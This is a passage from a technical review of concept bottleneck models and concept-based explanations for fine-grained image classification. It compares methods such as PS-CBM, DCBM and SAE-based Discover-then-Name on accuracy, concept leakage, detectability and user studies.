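The path can look more reasonable than it is. The path for a belted kingfisher went through "Songbirds & Passerines", although kingfishers aren't passerines, and one of the most active concepts was a vocal sac, which songbirds don't have. For a painted bunting, the last step relied on two nearly identical concepts for green wing feathers, not on the bird's blue head and red breast.

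### Sharing some concepts and reserving others

LaBo gives each class its own concepts, which leads to many near-duplicates. The label-free CBM puts all concepts in one pool, where the prediction for a class can depend on concepts meant for unrelated classes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise called PS-CBM in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*. Related classes share concepts, and each class can also have a few of its own.

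GPT-4o first writes concepts for each class from its name and a few varied photographs. A filter removes concepts that CLIP doesn't match well to the class's images. The procedure then merges concepts whose CLIP scores follow almost the same pattern across images, with a cosine similarity above a threshold between 0.9996 and 0.9999. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because CLIP's scores for different phrases are usually positive and similar in size. A merged concept belongs to every class its original concepts came from. Finally, the procedure keeps at most K exclusive concepts per class, meaning concepts that belong to that class alone.

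The concepts divide sensibly among the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Deer and horses share "hooves", cars and trucks share "headlights", and only birds have "a beak". But if CLIP responds almost identically to "pink bill" and "yellow bill", the procedure will merge them, and the two albatrosses will lose the concept meant to tell them apart.

Zhao and colleagues tested PS-CBM on 11 datasets with between 7 and 1,000 classes. PS-CBM averaged 78.3% accuracy with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, compared with 75.2% for VLG-CBM and 72.8% for LaBo. It used an average of 545 concepts per dataset, while LaBo used 7,900.

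They also propose a score that rewards both accuracy and a short list:

CEA = accuracy / (logₖ m)^0.25.

Here m is the number of concepts, and k is the fewest yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish the classes (8 for 200 classes, for example). Working backwards from the published scores, we estimate that PS-CBM used about 60 concepts for CIFAR-10, 500 for birds and 2,400 for ImageNet. The list still grows about 40-fold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes. The score penalises this growth only lightly, since doubling the ImageNet list would lower the score by about 2%.

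### What the methods achieve with hundreds of classes

Stammer and colleagues didn't test AnyBottle on more than 102 classes. The other four methods have results on the 200 bird species. The table compares each with the closest alternative in the same paper. The encoders differ between papers, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Source | Alternative | Accuracy of alternative | Accuracy of method | Black-box accuracy |
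|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esfandiarpoor and Bach | Ordinary generated descriptions | 65.2% | 66.0% | not reported |
| Shang and colleagues | Same model before adding concepts | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% |
| *Concept Flow Models* | LaBo with the same number of concepts | 65.1% | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | VLG-CBM | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |

The gains range from 0.6 to 2.6 points. Even with the concepts that Shang and colleagues added, the model was less accurate than a CBM trained on the human concept labels, which reached 65.1% with the same encoder.

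PS-CBM is the exception, because it was more accurate than a black-box linear classifier on the same image features. This was also true on the other ten datasets, including ImageNet (74.0% compared with 72.6%). Like the label-free CBM, PS-CBM appears to apply two linear steps in a row, so it can't draw any distinction that a single linear classifier couldn't. The extra accuracy must come from how the model was trained. The concept labels may have helped it find better weights.

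In *Concept Flow Models*, replacing the real concepts with random phrases lowered accuracy on birds by 13 points when the model used a single list of concepts and by 19 points when it used the tree. The tree therefore makes the model depend more on what the concepts mean, mostly by lowering accuracy with random phrases rather than by raising accuracy with real concepts.

The effect is much weaker on ImageNet. With 1,000 concepts in a single list, LaBo reached 72.9% accuracy with its own concepts and 72.8% with random phrases. We would expect this when there are more concepts than the encoder's 512 features. The tree reached 72.9% with real concepts and 69.6% with random phrases, so the meaning of the concepts accounts for only about 3 points of its accuracy on 1,000 classes.

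### When a concept is the class name in disguise

The easiest way to separate two neighbouring classes is to add a concept that belongs to only one of them. Such a concept can be a good explanation, as with the sparrow that has a dark spot on its breast. But if the model recognises the species first and infers the spot from it, as CBMs can when trained with class-level concept labels, the explanation is circular.

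The way PS-CBM labels its training images makes this likely. An image gets a positive label for a concept only if

- the image's class is on the concept's list of classes, and
- CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept is above 0.20.

Suppose the concept "pink bill" is assigned only to the Laysan albatross. A photograph of any other bird with a pink bill then gets a negative label for that concept, even if the bill fills the picture. To predict these labels correctly, the concept layer has to learn something about the species as well as the bill. VLG-CBM's labels have a similar problem.

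The threshold provides some indirect evidence. When Zhao and colleagues lowered it from 0.20 to 0.10, the average list grew only from 545 concepts to 548, so the lower threshold excluded very little. The labels probably depended almost entirely on the class, yet average accuracy was still 76.2%, about the same as the linear classifier's 76.3%. Average accuracy with the higher threshold was 78.4%, so checking whether CLIP found the concept in the image added only about 2 points.

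Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed one exclusive concept per class instead of none, and levelled off after two. We would expect this whether each class needed one real distinguishing feature or one concept that stood for its name. The ResNet-50 models for both birds and ImageNet allow one exclusive concept per class, so up to 200 of the roughly 500 bird concepts could stand for class names.

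Exclusive concepts aren't always necessary. With a stronger encoder, PS-CBM classified 102 kinds of flower with 99.5% accuracy without using any. However, shared concepts can also carry class information under this labelling rule, because each class can have its own combination of them.

AnyBottle can start with disguised class names too. For four of its six datasets, including the flowers, the selection begins with one pattern per class that responds mainly to that class. So up to 102 of the 166 flower patterns may come from this starting set rather than from the search for remaining errors. Stammer and colleagues argue that a concept closely tied to a class isn't automatically a shortcut, since a simple feature may be all that separates the classes. That is true of some classes, but we can't identify them from accuracy.

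*Concept Flow Models* deletes concepts that contain a class name, but this misses less obvious overlaps with the name. For example, "child-sized cleaning tool" was among the concepts that responded to a photograph of a "clean and jerk", a weightlifting movement, apparently because of the word "clean".

A better test is to vary the feature and the class separately. If "pink bill" measures the bill, its score should fall when a Laysan albatross's bill is hidden and rise when another bird has a pink bill. If "pink bill" is only a disguised class name, its score would do neither. Saralajew and colleagues ran the first kind of test by blurring parts of birds, and *SUB* provides synthetic pictures for the second.

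## Concepts discovered in images or inside the network

People and language models can only list distinctions they know about and have words for. AnyBottle instead chooses visual patterns first and names them later, and *ELUDE*'s unnamed features come directly from the network. Other methods also start from the images or the network, so they could find the mark that separates two species of sparrow even if no field guide mentions it. But someone then has to work out what each pattern means.

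### Discovering concepts one class at a time

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an early method of this kind. To explain the class "police van", ACE cuts 50 photographs of police vans into pieces at three sizes, from patches of texture to whole objects. It passes each piece through the network, groups the pieces that produce similar internal activations, and drops those that fit no group well. Each remaining group, such as tyres or police logos, is a concept. To measure a concept's importance, ACE shifts the network's activations for each police van photograph towards those of the concept and counts how often the score for "police van" rises.

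People found these groups coherent. When 30 participants picked the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. The pieces also contain a lot of information about the class. For 20 of the 100 ImageNet classes in the study, the network chose the right class more than 80% of the time when its input was only pieces of the four most important concepts, pasted at random onto a blank image. But a piece of lionfish skin contains much more information than the word "stripes", so this doesn't show that the concepts' names would be enough to identify the class.

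ACE extracts concepts separately for each class, so the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of classes, as Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) point out in *ConceptExplainer*. They extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes, or about 8.5 per class. At that rate, all 1,000 classes would have about 8,500 concepts.

Many of those concepts would be near-duplicates. The white wolf and the Samoyed, a white dog, each have a concept that shows white fur. Huang and colleagues therefore group similar concepts from different classes so users can see what the classes share. White fur helps explain why a network might mistake a Samoyed for a white wolf, but not why it chose one over the other.

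ACE groups whatever recurs in the photographs of one class, whether or not another class shares it. White fur can get a top importance score for both wolves and Samoyeds because it can raise both class scores. Grouping concepts across classes can also hide a difference. If wolf fur and Samoyed fur end up in the same group, the system treats them as equivalent, even if the network can distinguish them by texture.

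### A shared pool of image regions

*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) builds one pool of concepts for all classes. A segmentation or detection model finds regions, from parts of objects to whole objects, in about 50 training images per class. CLIP turns each region into a vector, and clustering sorts the regions into 2,048 groups. The average vector of each group is a concept, and its score for a new image depends on how closely the image's vector points in the same direction. A linear layer with an L1 penalty then predicts the class from these scores.

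The table compares one version of this model with a linear classifier on the same CLIP encoder.

| Dataset | Classes | Linear classifier | DCBM | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 87.5% | 85.6% | 1.9 |
| CUB | 200 | 85.7% | 82.4% | 3.3 |
| Places365 | 365 | 55.4% | 52.1% | 3.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 83.9% | 77.8% | 6.1 |

The gap never shrinks as the number of classes grows, a much clearer pattern than the label-free CBM showed. Every row uses the same encoder and number of concepts, but the similarity of the classes varies.

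The 2,048 concept scores probably don't lack information, because the encoder has only 768 features. The L1 penalty and the training are more likely causes, since the pool has about 200 concepts per class for CIFAR-10 but only two for ImageNet. Prasse and colleagues found that a pool of 4,096 concepts improved accuracy on ImageNet, while 256 worked better for CIFAR-10.

Prasse and colleagues also tested whether the concepts respond to the right image. They placed a photograph in a two-by-two grid with three others from the same dataset and measured how much of the evidence for its five most important concepts fell in the correct quarter. The share was 65% for scenes and 34% for birds, and an even spread would give 25%. They note that different bird species often have similar beaks, so a beak concept also responds to the other birds. The concepts behind a prediction are thus much less specific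 to the photograph when the classes look alike.

The method names its concepts last, and the names don't affect the predictions. Each concept gets the common English word closest to it according to CLIP. Some of these names are odd. For example, one important concept for a hockey scene is named "thirds", perhaps because a hockey match has three periods. Prasse and colleagues advise users to trust the pictures more than the words.

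### Keeping only a few concepts for each image

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, take their concepts from inside the network. They write the network's activations for many images as a table A and approximate it as

A ≈ U·C.

Each row of C is a concept direction that all images share, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one image contains. None of the entries can be negative, so the method describes an image by adding parts together. In one example, erasing the blade from a picture of a saw lowered the score of the saw-blade concept from about 0.5 to 0.25.

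Their model then keeps only the highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. Without this step, nearly the whole pool can affect the choice between classes even when the weights per class are limited, because each class can use a different short list of concepts. On ImageNet, an average of 4,238 concepts influenced the label-free CBM's scores for each image, compared with 42 in the selective model.

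| Dataset | Classes | Black-box accuracy | All discovered concepts | Selected concepts | Share of concepts active per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 76.7% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 32.1% |
| Places365 | 365 | 53.7% | 52.4% | 51.2% | 8.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 1.4% |

The accuracy gap is no larger for 1,000 classes than for 200. Schrodi and colleagues used a larger pool for datasets with more classes, which may be why their gap doesn't grow as it does for DCBM. Selection also leaves a user who wants to know why the model preferred one ImageNet class to another with at most a few dozen concepts to compare.

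When the model kept fewer concepts per image, accuracy with random directions fell quickly, while accuracy with discovered concepts stayed high. This is good evidence that the discovered directions summarise the network's activations efficiently, but weaker evidence that they mean anything to people, because the method fits them to those activations. Schrodi and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o to name the concepts. Many of the names were poor, especially for abstract concepts, so the explanations mainly use example images.

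### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features. Let a be the list of numbers that a classifier computes for an image. The SAE first turns it into a new list,

h = ReLU(W_E·a + b_E),

where the ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one SAE feature, and h is usually longer than a. The SAE then tries to recover the original numbers:

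â = W_D·h + b_D.

Each column of W_D is the direction that one SAE feature adds to the result. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ·Σⱼ hⱼ.

The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding a, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. Together they favour solutions in which each image activates only a few features but the wide layer as a whole covers many patterns. Training requires no class or concept labels.

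A wider layer can make finer distinctions. The Transformer Circuits Thread, published by the AI company Anthropic, describes SAEs of three sizes for the same small language model. With 512 SAE features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, many more responded to base64. This is called feature splitting, and it can reveal distinctions that hardly anyone would have thought to list.

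Splitting also matters for explaining predictions. A language model is in effect a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), usually tens of thousands of them. In the smallest SAE, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing made general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The largest SAE had one feature for "the" in machine-learning texts, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which favoured "quotient" and "subgroup". Unlike the general feature, these finer features explain why the model predicts one technical word instead of another.

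In an image network, a feature for streaked brown birds might split in the same way until each sparrow species has its own. But each SAE feature may then be no more than a label for its species.

There is no obvious size at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. Researchers at Anthropic conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. In later work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, they still had no clear evidence that they had found the "true features" or all of them. Chance also affects which features are found. When they compared SAEs for two language models that differed only in their random starting values, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72.

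Zhang and colleagues prove a further limit on splitting. Suppose we identify a sparrow species by requiring that every SAE feature in a set be active. If some photographs of another species lie between the sparrow's photographs in the network's activations, any set of features that works for all the sparrow's photographs will also be active for those, however wide the layer is. A CBM's final layer can avoid this limit by adding and subtracting features, but then a short list of features that are present no longer identifies the species.

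### Naming the features and building a classifier

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) turn SAE features into a concept bottleneck. They train an SAE on CLIP's image features from a large collection of captioned photographs, without using the captions. They then name each SAE feature by comparing its direction with CLIP's representations of 20,000 common English words and choosing the closest word. They use the same SAE for every dataset and train only a new final linear layer for each.

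With a ResNet-50 encoder, the model was 1.1 points less accurate than a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, 2.8 points less on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 points less on ImageNet. On the 365 scenes of Places365, it was 0.1 points more accurate. The gap therefore doesn't grow steadily with the number of classes, even though the pool of concepts is the same for all four datasets.

The names often fit the images, but they can be too coarse. Two SAE features both got the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the features got those names. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. So an SAE can find a useful distinction that is missing from the explanation people read. If the classes were types of bridge, the explanation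 might list "bridge" as evidence both for and against the same class.

General features also do poorly when each prediction can use only a few of them. De Santis and colleagues tested Discover-then-Name with a limit of about five contributing concepts. With the better of two encoders, its accuracy was 60.2% on ImageNet and 48.1% on birds. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30, accuracy rose to 70.0% on ImageNet and 66.2% on birds. The larger increase for birds suggests that separating similar species takes many general features. Rao and colleagues, who developed Discover-then-Name, suggest using SAEs with hundreds of thousands or millions of concepts, particularly for fine-grained classes.

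De Santis and colleagues' own model uses an SAE trained on the features of the classifier it is meant to explain. GPT-4.1 names each SAE feature from ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't. Half the inactive images are chosen to look as similar as possible to the active ones, which encourages names that describe fine differences. For example, the finished model uses ports and antennas to recognise both modems and radios, but tells them apart by the modem's indicator lights and the radio's control knobs.

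They treat each name as a guess about what the SAE feature detects. GPT-4.1 therefore labels up to 1,000 images for each named concept, and a new concept layer learns from those labels. The concept scores matched GPT-4.1's labels on test images well, with an AUC of 90% for birds and 89% for ImageNet. But in most of these images the original SAE feature was either very active or inactive, so borderline cases might be harder.

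Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. To keep this affordable, De Santis and colleagues made the SAE at most four times as wide as the layer it rebuilds, which limits how finely the features can split. SAEs for language models can be up to 256 times as wide.

Leakage also remains. On birds, the real concepts were more accurate than random words when only three to five concepts contributed to a prediction, but about equally accurate with ten or more.

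Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use SAE features only to generate candidate names. A language model with image input describes the images that activate each feature most strongly, proposes concepts and rejects those that aren't visible or useful for the task. The method then selects concepts whose CLIP text representations c₁, c₂, … can together rebuild the images' representations:

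image ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ.

The weights w are the concept scores, and most of them are zero for any one image. A linear layer predicts the class from the rebuilt representation.

The model's average accuracy on 11 datasets was 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier. It was slightly more accurate than the linear classifier on the 200 bird species and on ImageNet. Its largest shortfall, 1.8 points, was on seven kinds of skin lesion.

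These results are little evidence of whether the concepts describe the images correctly. Gong and colleagues also classified the rebuilt representations by comparing them with the class names, without any training images. On every dataset, accuracy was within 0.3 points of that of the original representations. The weighted sum evidently keeps nearly all the class information, but even a weighted sum of random directions can do this.

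### When a general feature has gaps

Finer SAE features can make the general ones less reliable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an SAE feature in a language model that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It activated on most such words but not on "short". A feature specific to "short" activated instead, and it also carried the information that the word begins with S. When the researchers removed that information from the specific feature, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

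They call this feature absorption, and the penalty in the SAE's training causes it. Every Dalmatian is spotted, so a network might represent a Dalmatian as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for "spotted" and one for everything else about the breed. If the SAE has a separate feature for each direction, each feature has strength 1 and the total penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum can rebuild the same activations with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "Dalmatian" feature that includes the spots, and a "spotted" feature that responds to leopards and ladybirds but not to Dalmatians.

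Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the more general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features, so the settings that give finer and shorter explanations also produce more gaps.

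This could make explanations misleading for a classifier with many similar classes. A user comparing a Dalmatian with another breed might see the "spotted" feature at zero and conclude that spots played no part in the decision. Discover-then-Name uses the SAE's features directly, so any such gap would also appear in its explanations. De Santis and colleagues' extra labelling step could fill some of the gaps, because GPT-4.1 can label a Dalmatian as spotted even when the SAE feature is inactive.

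## Whether networks can detect finer concepts and people can use them

A finer-grained concept improves an explanation only if a network can detect it and a person can use it. Networks can often detect coarse concepts, but these don't separate the classes. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained concept bottleneck models on a dataset with 158 classes and only 40 concepts, all object parts. The models got about 98% of the concept labels right, but a classifier that used the true concept labels identified the class only about 12% of the time. Finer concepts could separate more of these classes, but they tend to be rarer and harder to see.

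### Concepts that are harder to detect than their classes

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well networks detect concepts and classes. They trained a linear detector for each concept on the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. For the classes, they used the scores of the models they wanted to explain.

Their measure builds on average precision (AP). To calculate AP, we rank all the images by a detector's score and go down the list. At each image that really has the concept, we note the precision, which is the share of images so far that have it. AP is the average of these values. A random ranking has an AP roughly equal to the share of images with the concept, so AP flatters common concepts. Normalised AP avoids this by computing precision as if every concept and class were equally common:

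precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Here the detector has found a share R of the images with the concept so far and wrongly included a share F of the images without it, and π is the assumed frequency, 1/365 for scenes and 1/200 for birds.

The median normalised AP was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scenes. For birds, the medians were 2.3% for the 112 concepts and 65.9% for the 200 species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in its explanation each scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For each of ten randomly sampled scenes, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to detect than the scene itself.

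If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than it detects toilets or bathtubs, it may be relying on something else that bathrooms have in common. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore treat learnability as necessary for a correct explanation. That seems slightly too strong, because combining several unreliable concepts can produce a reliable decision. In the made-up case with ten concepts, three readings that were each 90% reliable gave the right class 97% of the time.

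The argument is stronger for neighbouring classes. If two sparrows differ only in a breast spot, a model that relies only on the listed concepts can't tell them apart more reliably than it detects the spot. A model that does better must be using information beyond the listed concepts.

The medians probably exaggerate the problem, though. Suppose a detector finds half the birds with black wings and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its precision is only 2.5% if we assume that 1 in 200 birds has black wings, but 68% if 30% of them actually do. A median of 2.3% therefore doesn't mean that the detectors are nearly always wrong.

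The comparison also favours the classes, because the class scores come from networks trained to recognise those classes. For scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used features from a network trained on scenes, but they don't report a similar check for birds.

### Different probe images, different concepts

The explanation also depends on which images have concept labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Dog was an important concept for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

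Other kinds of explanation also changed with the dataset. One method names individual units inside the network, and it gave about half of 123 units very different names with the two datasets. For example, it named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another method finds a direction in the network's features for each concept. Both datasets gave directions that detected the concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

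The datasets contain very different pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedrooms are often close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed. Even a new last layer, trained on all the network's features, could reproduce only 63.7% of its predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. (The second figure is a rough stand-in for the 365-class ceiling missing from *ELUDE*.)

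Finer concepts probably make this dependence worse. A concept that occurs in only 20 probe images can get a large weight because of a few coincidences, which would tend to average out for "sky" because it occurs in thousands of images.

### How well current models see fine details

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. In multiple-choice questions, one of these models, InternVL3, correctly told birds from insects 99.8% of the time. It was right 90.8% of the time when the options were different genera, such as an albatross and a gull, but only 61.2% of the time when they were species of the same genus.

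It also struggled with the features that separate such species. On the CUB photographs, it identified colours 47% of the time, patterns 50% and shapes 31%, though noisy labels probably lower these figures. It did well on eye colour (85%) and badly on tail shape (10%). Yet a linear classifier trained on visual features from this family of models identified the 200 species with 91.7% accuracy, so concepts can still be harder to get from a model than classes.

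The version of InternVL3 in the benchmark is a small open model, so the strongest models may score higher. Newer models in the same tests improved more on pattern and length than on colour and shape.

Concept bottleneck models mostly failed to detect the changed features of the synthetic birds in *SUB*. CLIP and similar encoders, which supply the scores for many generated concept lists, also did poorly. When choosing among the possible values of a feature, they picked the new value in 39–47% of cases, compared with 92% for people and 9% by chance. In another 18–27% of cases, they chose the species' usual value, although it was no longer in the picture.

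But the researchers kept only the pictures in which an earlier InternVL model recognised the new feature. A network can therefore detect these changes, at least when someone asks it directly about one feature and selects the clearest pictures.

Alshami and colleagues repeated the test on six kinds of concept bottleneck model, which detected the new feature in 28–34% of cases. Five of the six had concept accuracies of 95–96% on ordinary CUB photographs, so concept accuracy did not reveal the problem.

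Restricting each detector to part of the image may help. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) used separate detectors for different regions of the bird, and checked whether each scored the new value above the species' usual one. With labels for individual images, they did so 62.8% of the time, compared with 52.3% for a detector given the whole bird and 50% for chance. The separate detectors did much worse on the head than elsewhere (33.2% against 71.9% in one comparison), perhaps because a single detector covered 112 head features.

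Fine details are also easier to lose in a bad photograph. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) added noise, blur and other damage to images. At the harshest level, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet images and 89–100% of bird images, averaged over the types of damage. Accuracy also collapsed, so we would expect the explanations to change, but some concepts changed more than others. In DCBM, whose concepts come from image regions, the stable concepts were large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the fragile ones were small, thin pieces. On moderately damaged bird photographs, a DCBM that kept only the most stable quarter of its concepts was 9.5 points more accurate than the full model. Removing fragile concepts can make a model more robust, but it may also remove the small marks that separate neighbouring classes.

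### How many concepts people can check

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran a study with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at a photograph and ticked the concepts they could see in it from a list. The screen updated the scores of four candidate classes as they ticked, and they then guessed which class the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

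| Explanation | Participants | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Accuracy at predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' ticks gave the model's class the highest score. The researchers chose only photographs for which perfect ticks would do this, so mistakes in recognising concepts caused the entire shortfall from 100%.

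With longer lists, participants took more time and missed more of the concepts, but their accuracy at predicting the model barely changed. The extra concepts may have compensated for the extra mistakes, as redundant concepts do in a linear formula. Participants also spent less time on each concept (1.4 seconds with 32 concepts, 2.2 seconds with eight), so they may have missed some because they rushed rather than because they couldn't recognize them.

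Participants then chose their preferred balance between a short explanation and one that reproduced more of the model's predictions. Most (82%) chose lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 as an upper bound, but this reflects what participants preferred. The study didn't measure how many concepts people can handle, and nobody had to work with 64. The participants also had little knowledge of machine learning, and someone who debugs classifiers for a living might accept a longer list. The study used only four candidate classes, so we can't infer from it how people would cope with hundreds.

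Newer studies have looked at whether concepts improve people's decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. When the model was accurate, players chose the right move 84.6% of the time without concepts and 91.0% with them. Letting players correct the concepts brought no significant further gain.

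In a companion study, 12 dermatology doctors and trainees diagnosed skin conditions with a model's help. They made 93 changes to its concept scores, but only 14 changed its diagnosis. Participants who made no changes agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. These tasks had two diagnoses or a few possible moves, so they offer little evidence about classifiers with many similar classes.

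A short list of concepts also has to be correct. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, scored models by combining their accuracy, the share of concepts they leave unused, and the share of their active concepts that are really present. In their study with people, this score matched participants' trust better than standard measures did.

### Comparing a class only with its closest rival

A user who wants to know why a model chose one sparrow species may need only the few concepts that separate it from the closest alternative, rather than the model's whole list. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a spout, which explains why an object is a teapot rather than a vase but not everything that makes it a teapot.

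Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, calculate how much each concept contributes to the difference between two class scores. When the scores are linear in the concepts, the contribution is

amount of the concept × (its weight for the chosen class − its weight for the rival).

In the 37-concept explanation of "bedroom", a bed had a weight of +4.2 and a telephone had a weight of −0.2. Suppose the weights for "hotel room" are +4.0 and +0.9. If a photograph contains both objects, the bed gives "bedroom" an advantage of only 0.2 over "hotel room", while the telephone gives "hotel room" an advantage of 1.1. The most important concept for "bedroom" therefore contributes little to the choice between the two classes, and a concept near the bottom of the list matters much more.

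Visser and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained on ImageNet. Much of its evidence for a beagle was also evidence for an English foxhound, so it partly cancelled out. More concepts clearly favoured the beagle over a Rhodesian ridgeback, a pair the network confused less often. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts with the largest contributions changed the difference between the two classes' scores more than removing two random concepts did.

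But for the beagle and the foxhound, removing the top two concepts also changed the network's evidence that the animal was a dog. The method had found these concepts in the network without labels, and they still mixed features the breeds share with features that distinguish them. Contrasting two classes only selects the most useful concepts from a list, so the selected concepts may still be too coarse to tell the classes apart.

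Six well-chosen concepts are easier to check than 112. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) built a model for two real species that look alike, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, using six concepts whose labels differ between them, such as a yellow eyebrow and a striped chest. The researchers had to exclude photographs in which the chest or sides were hidden. In a pilot with 14 people, participants named the right sparrow 73% of the time unaided and 82% when they saw the model's answer without any concepts. To help more than the answer alone, concepts would have to raise accuracy above 82%.

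A classifier can still use many concepts while showing people only a few. In *ConSim* (2025), which used language models in place of human users, the best total number of concepts was often very high because the explanations displayed only the most important ones. This gives people much less to read, but it doesn't make the concepts easier to detect. Those that distinguish neighbouring classes are often small marks that networks detect poorly.

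A contrast between two classes also hides mistakes that affect both. If a model labels a wren as one of two sparrows, the breast spot may explain why that sparrow scored higher than the other, but not why the model mistook a wren for a sparrow. The evidence that caused the error raised both sparrow scores, so it cancelled out in the comparison. A user could compare the sparrow with a wren instead, but only if they suspected a wren.

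We also can't infer from one contrast how the classifier treats other images. With 200 classes there are 19,900 pairs, and checking one photograph for each would take about 96 hours at 17.4 seconds per check, the median time for eight concepts. Checking each class only against its closest rivals would be much quicker but would miss unexpected confusions. Either way, one photograph per pair isn't enough to establish whether the same concepts separate the two classes in other pictures.
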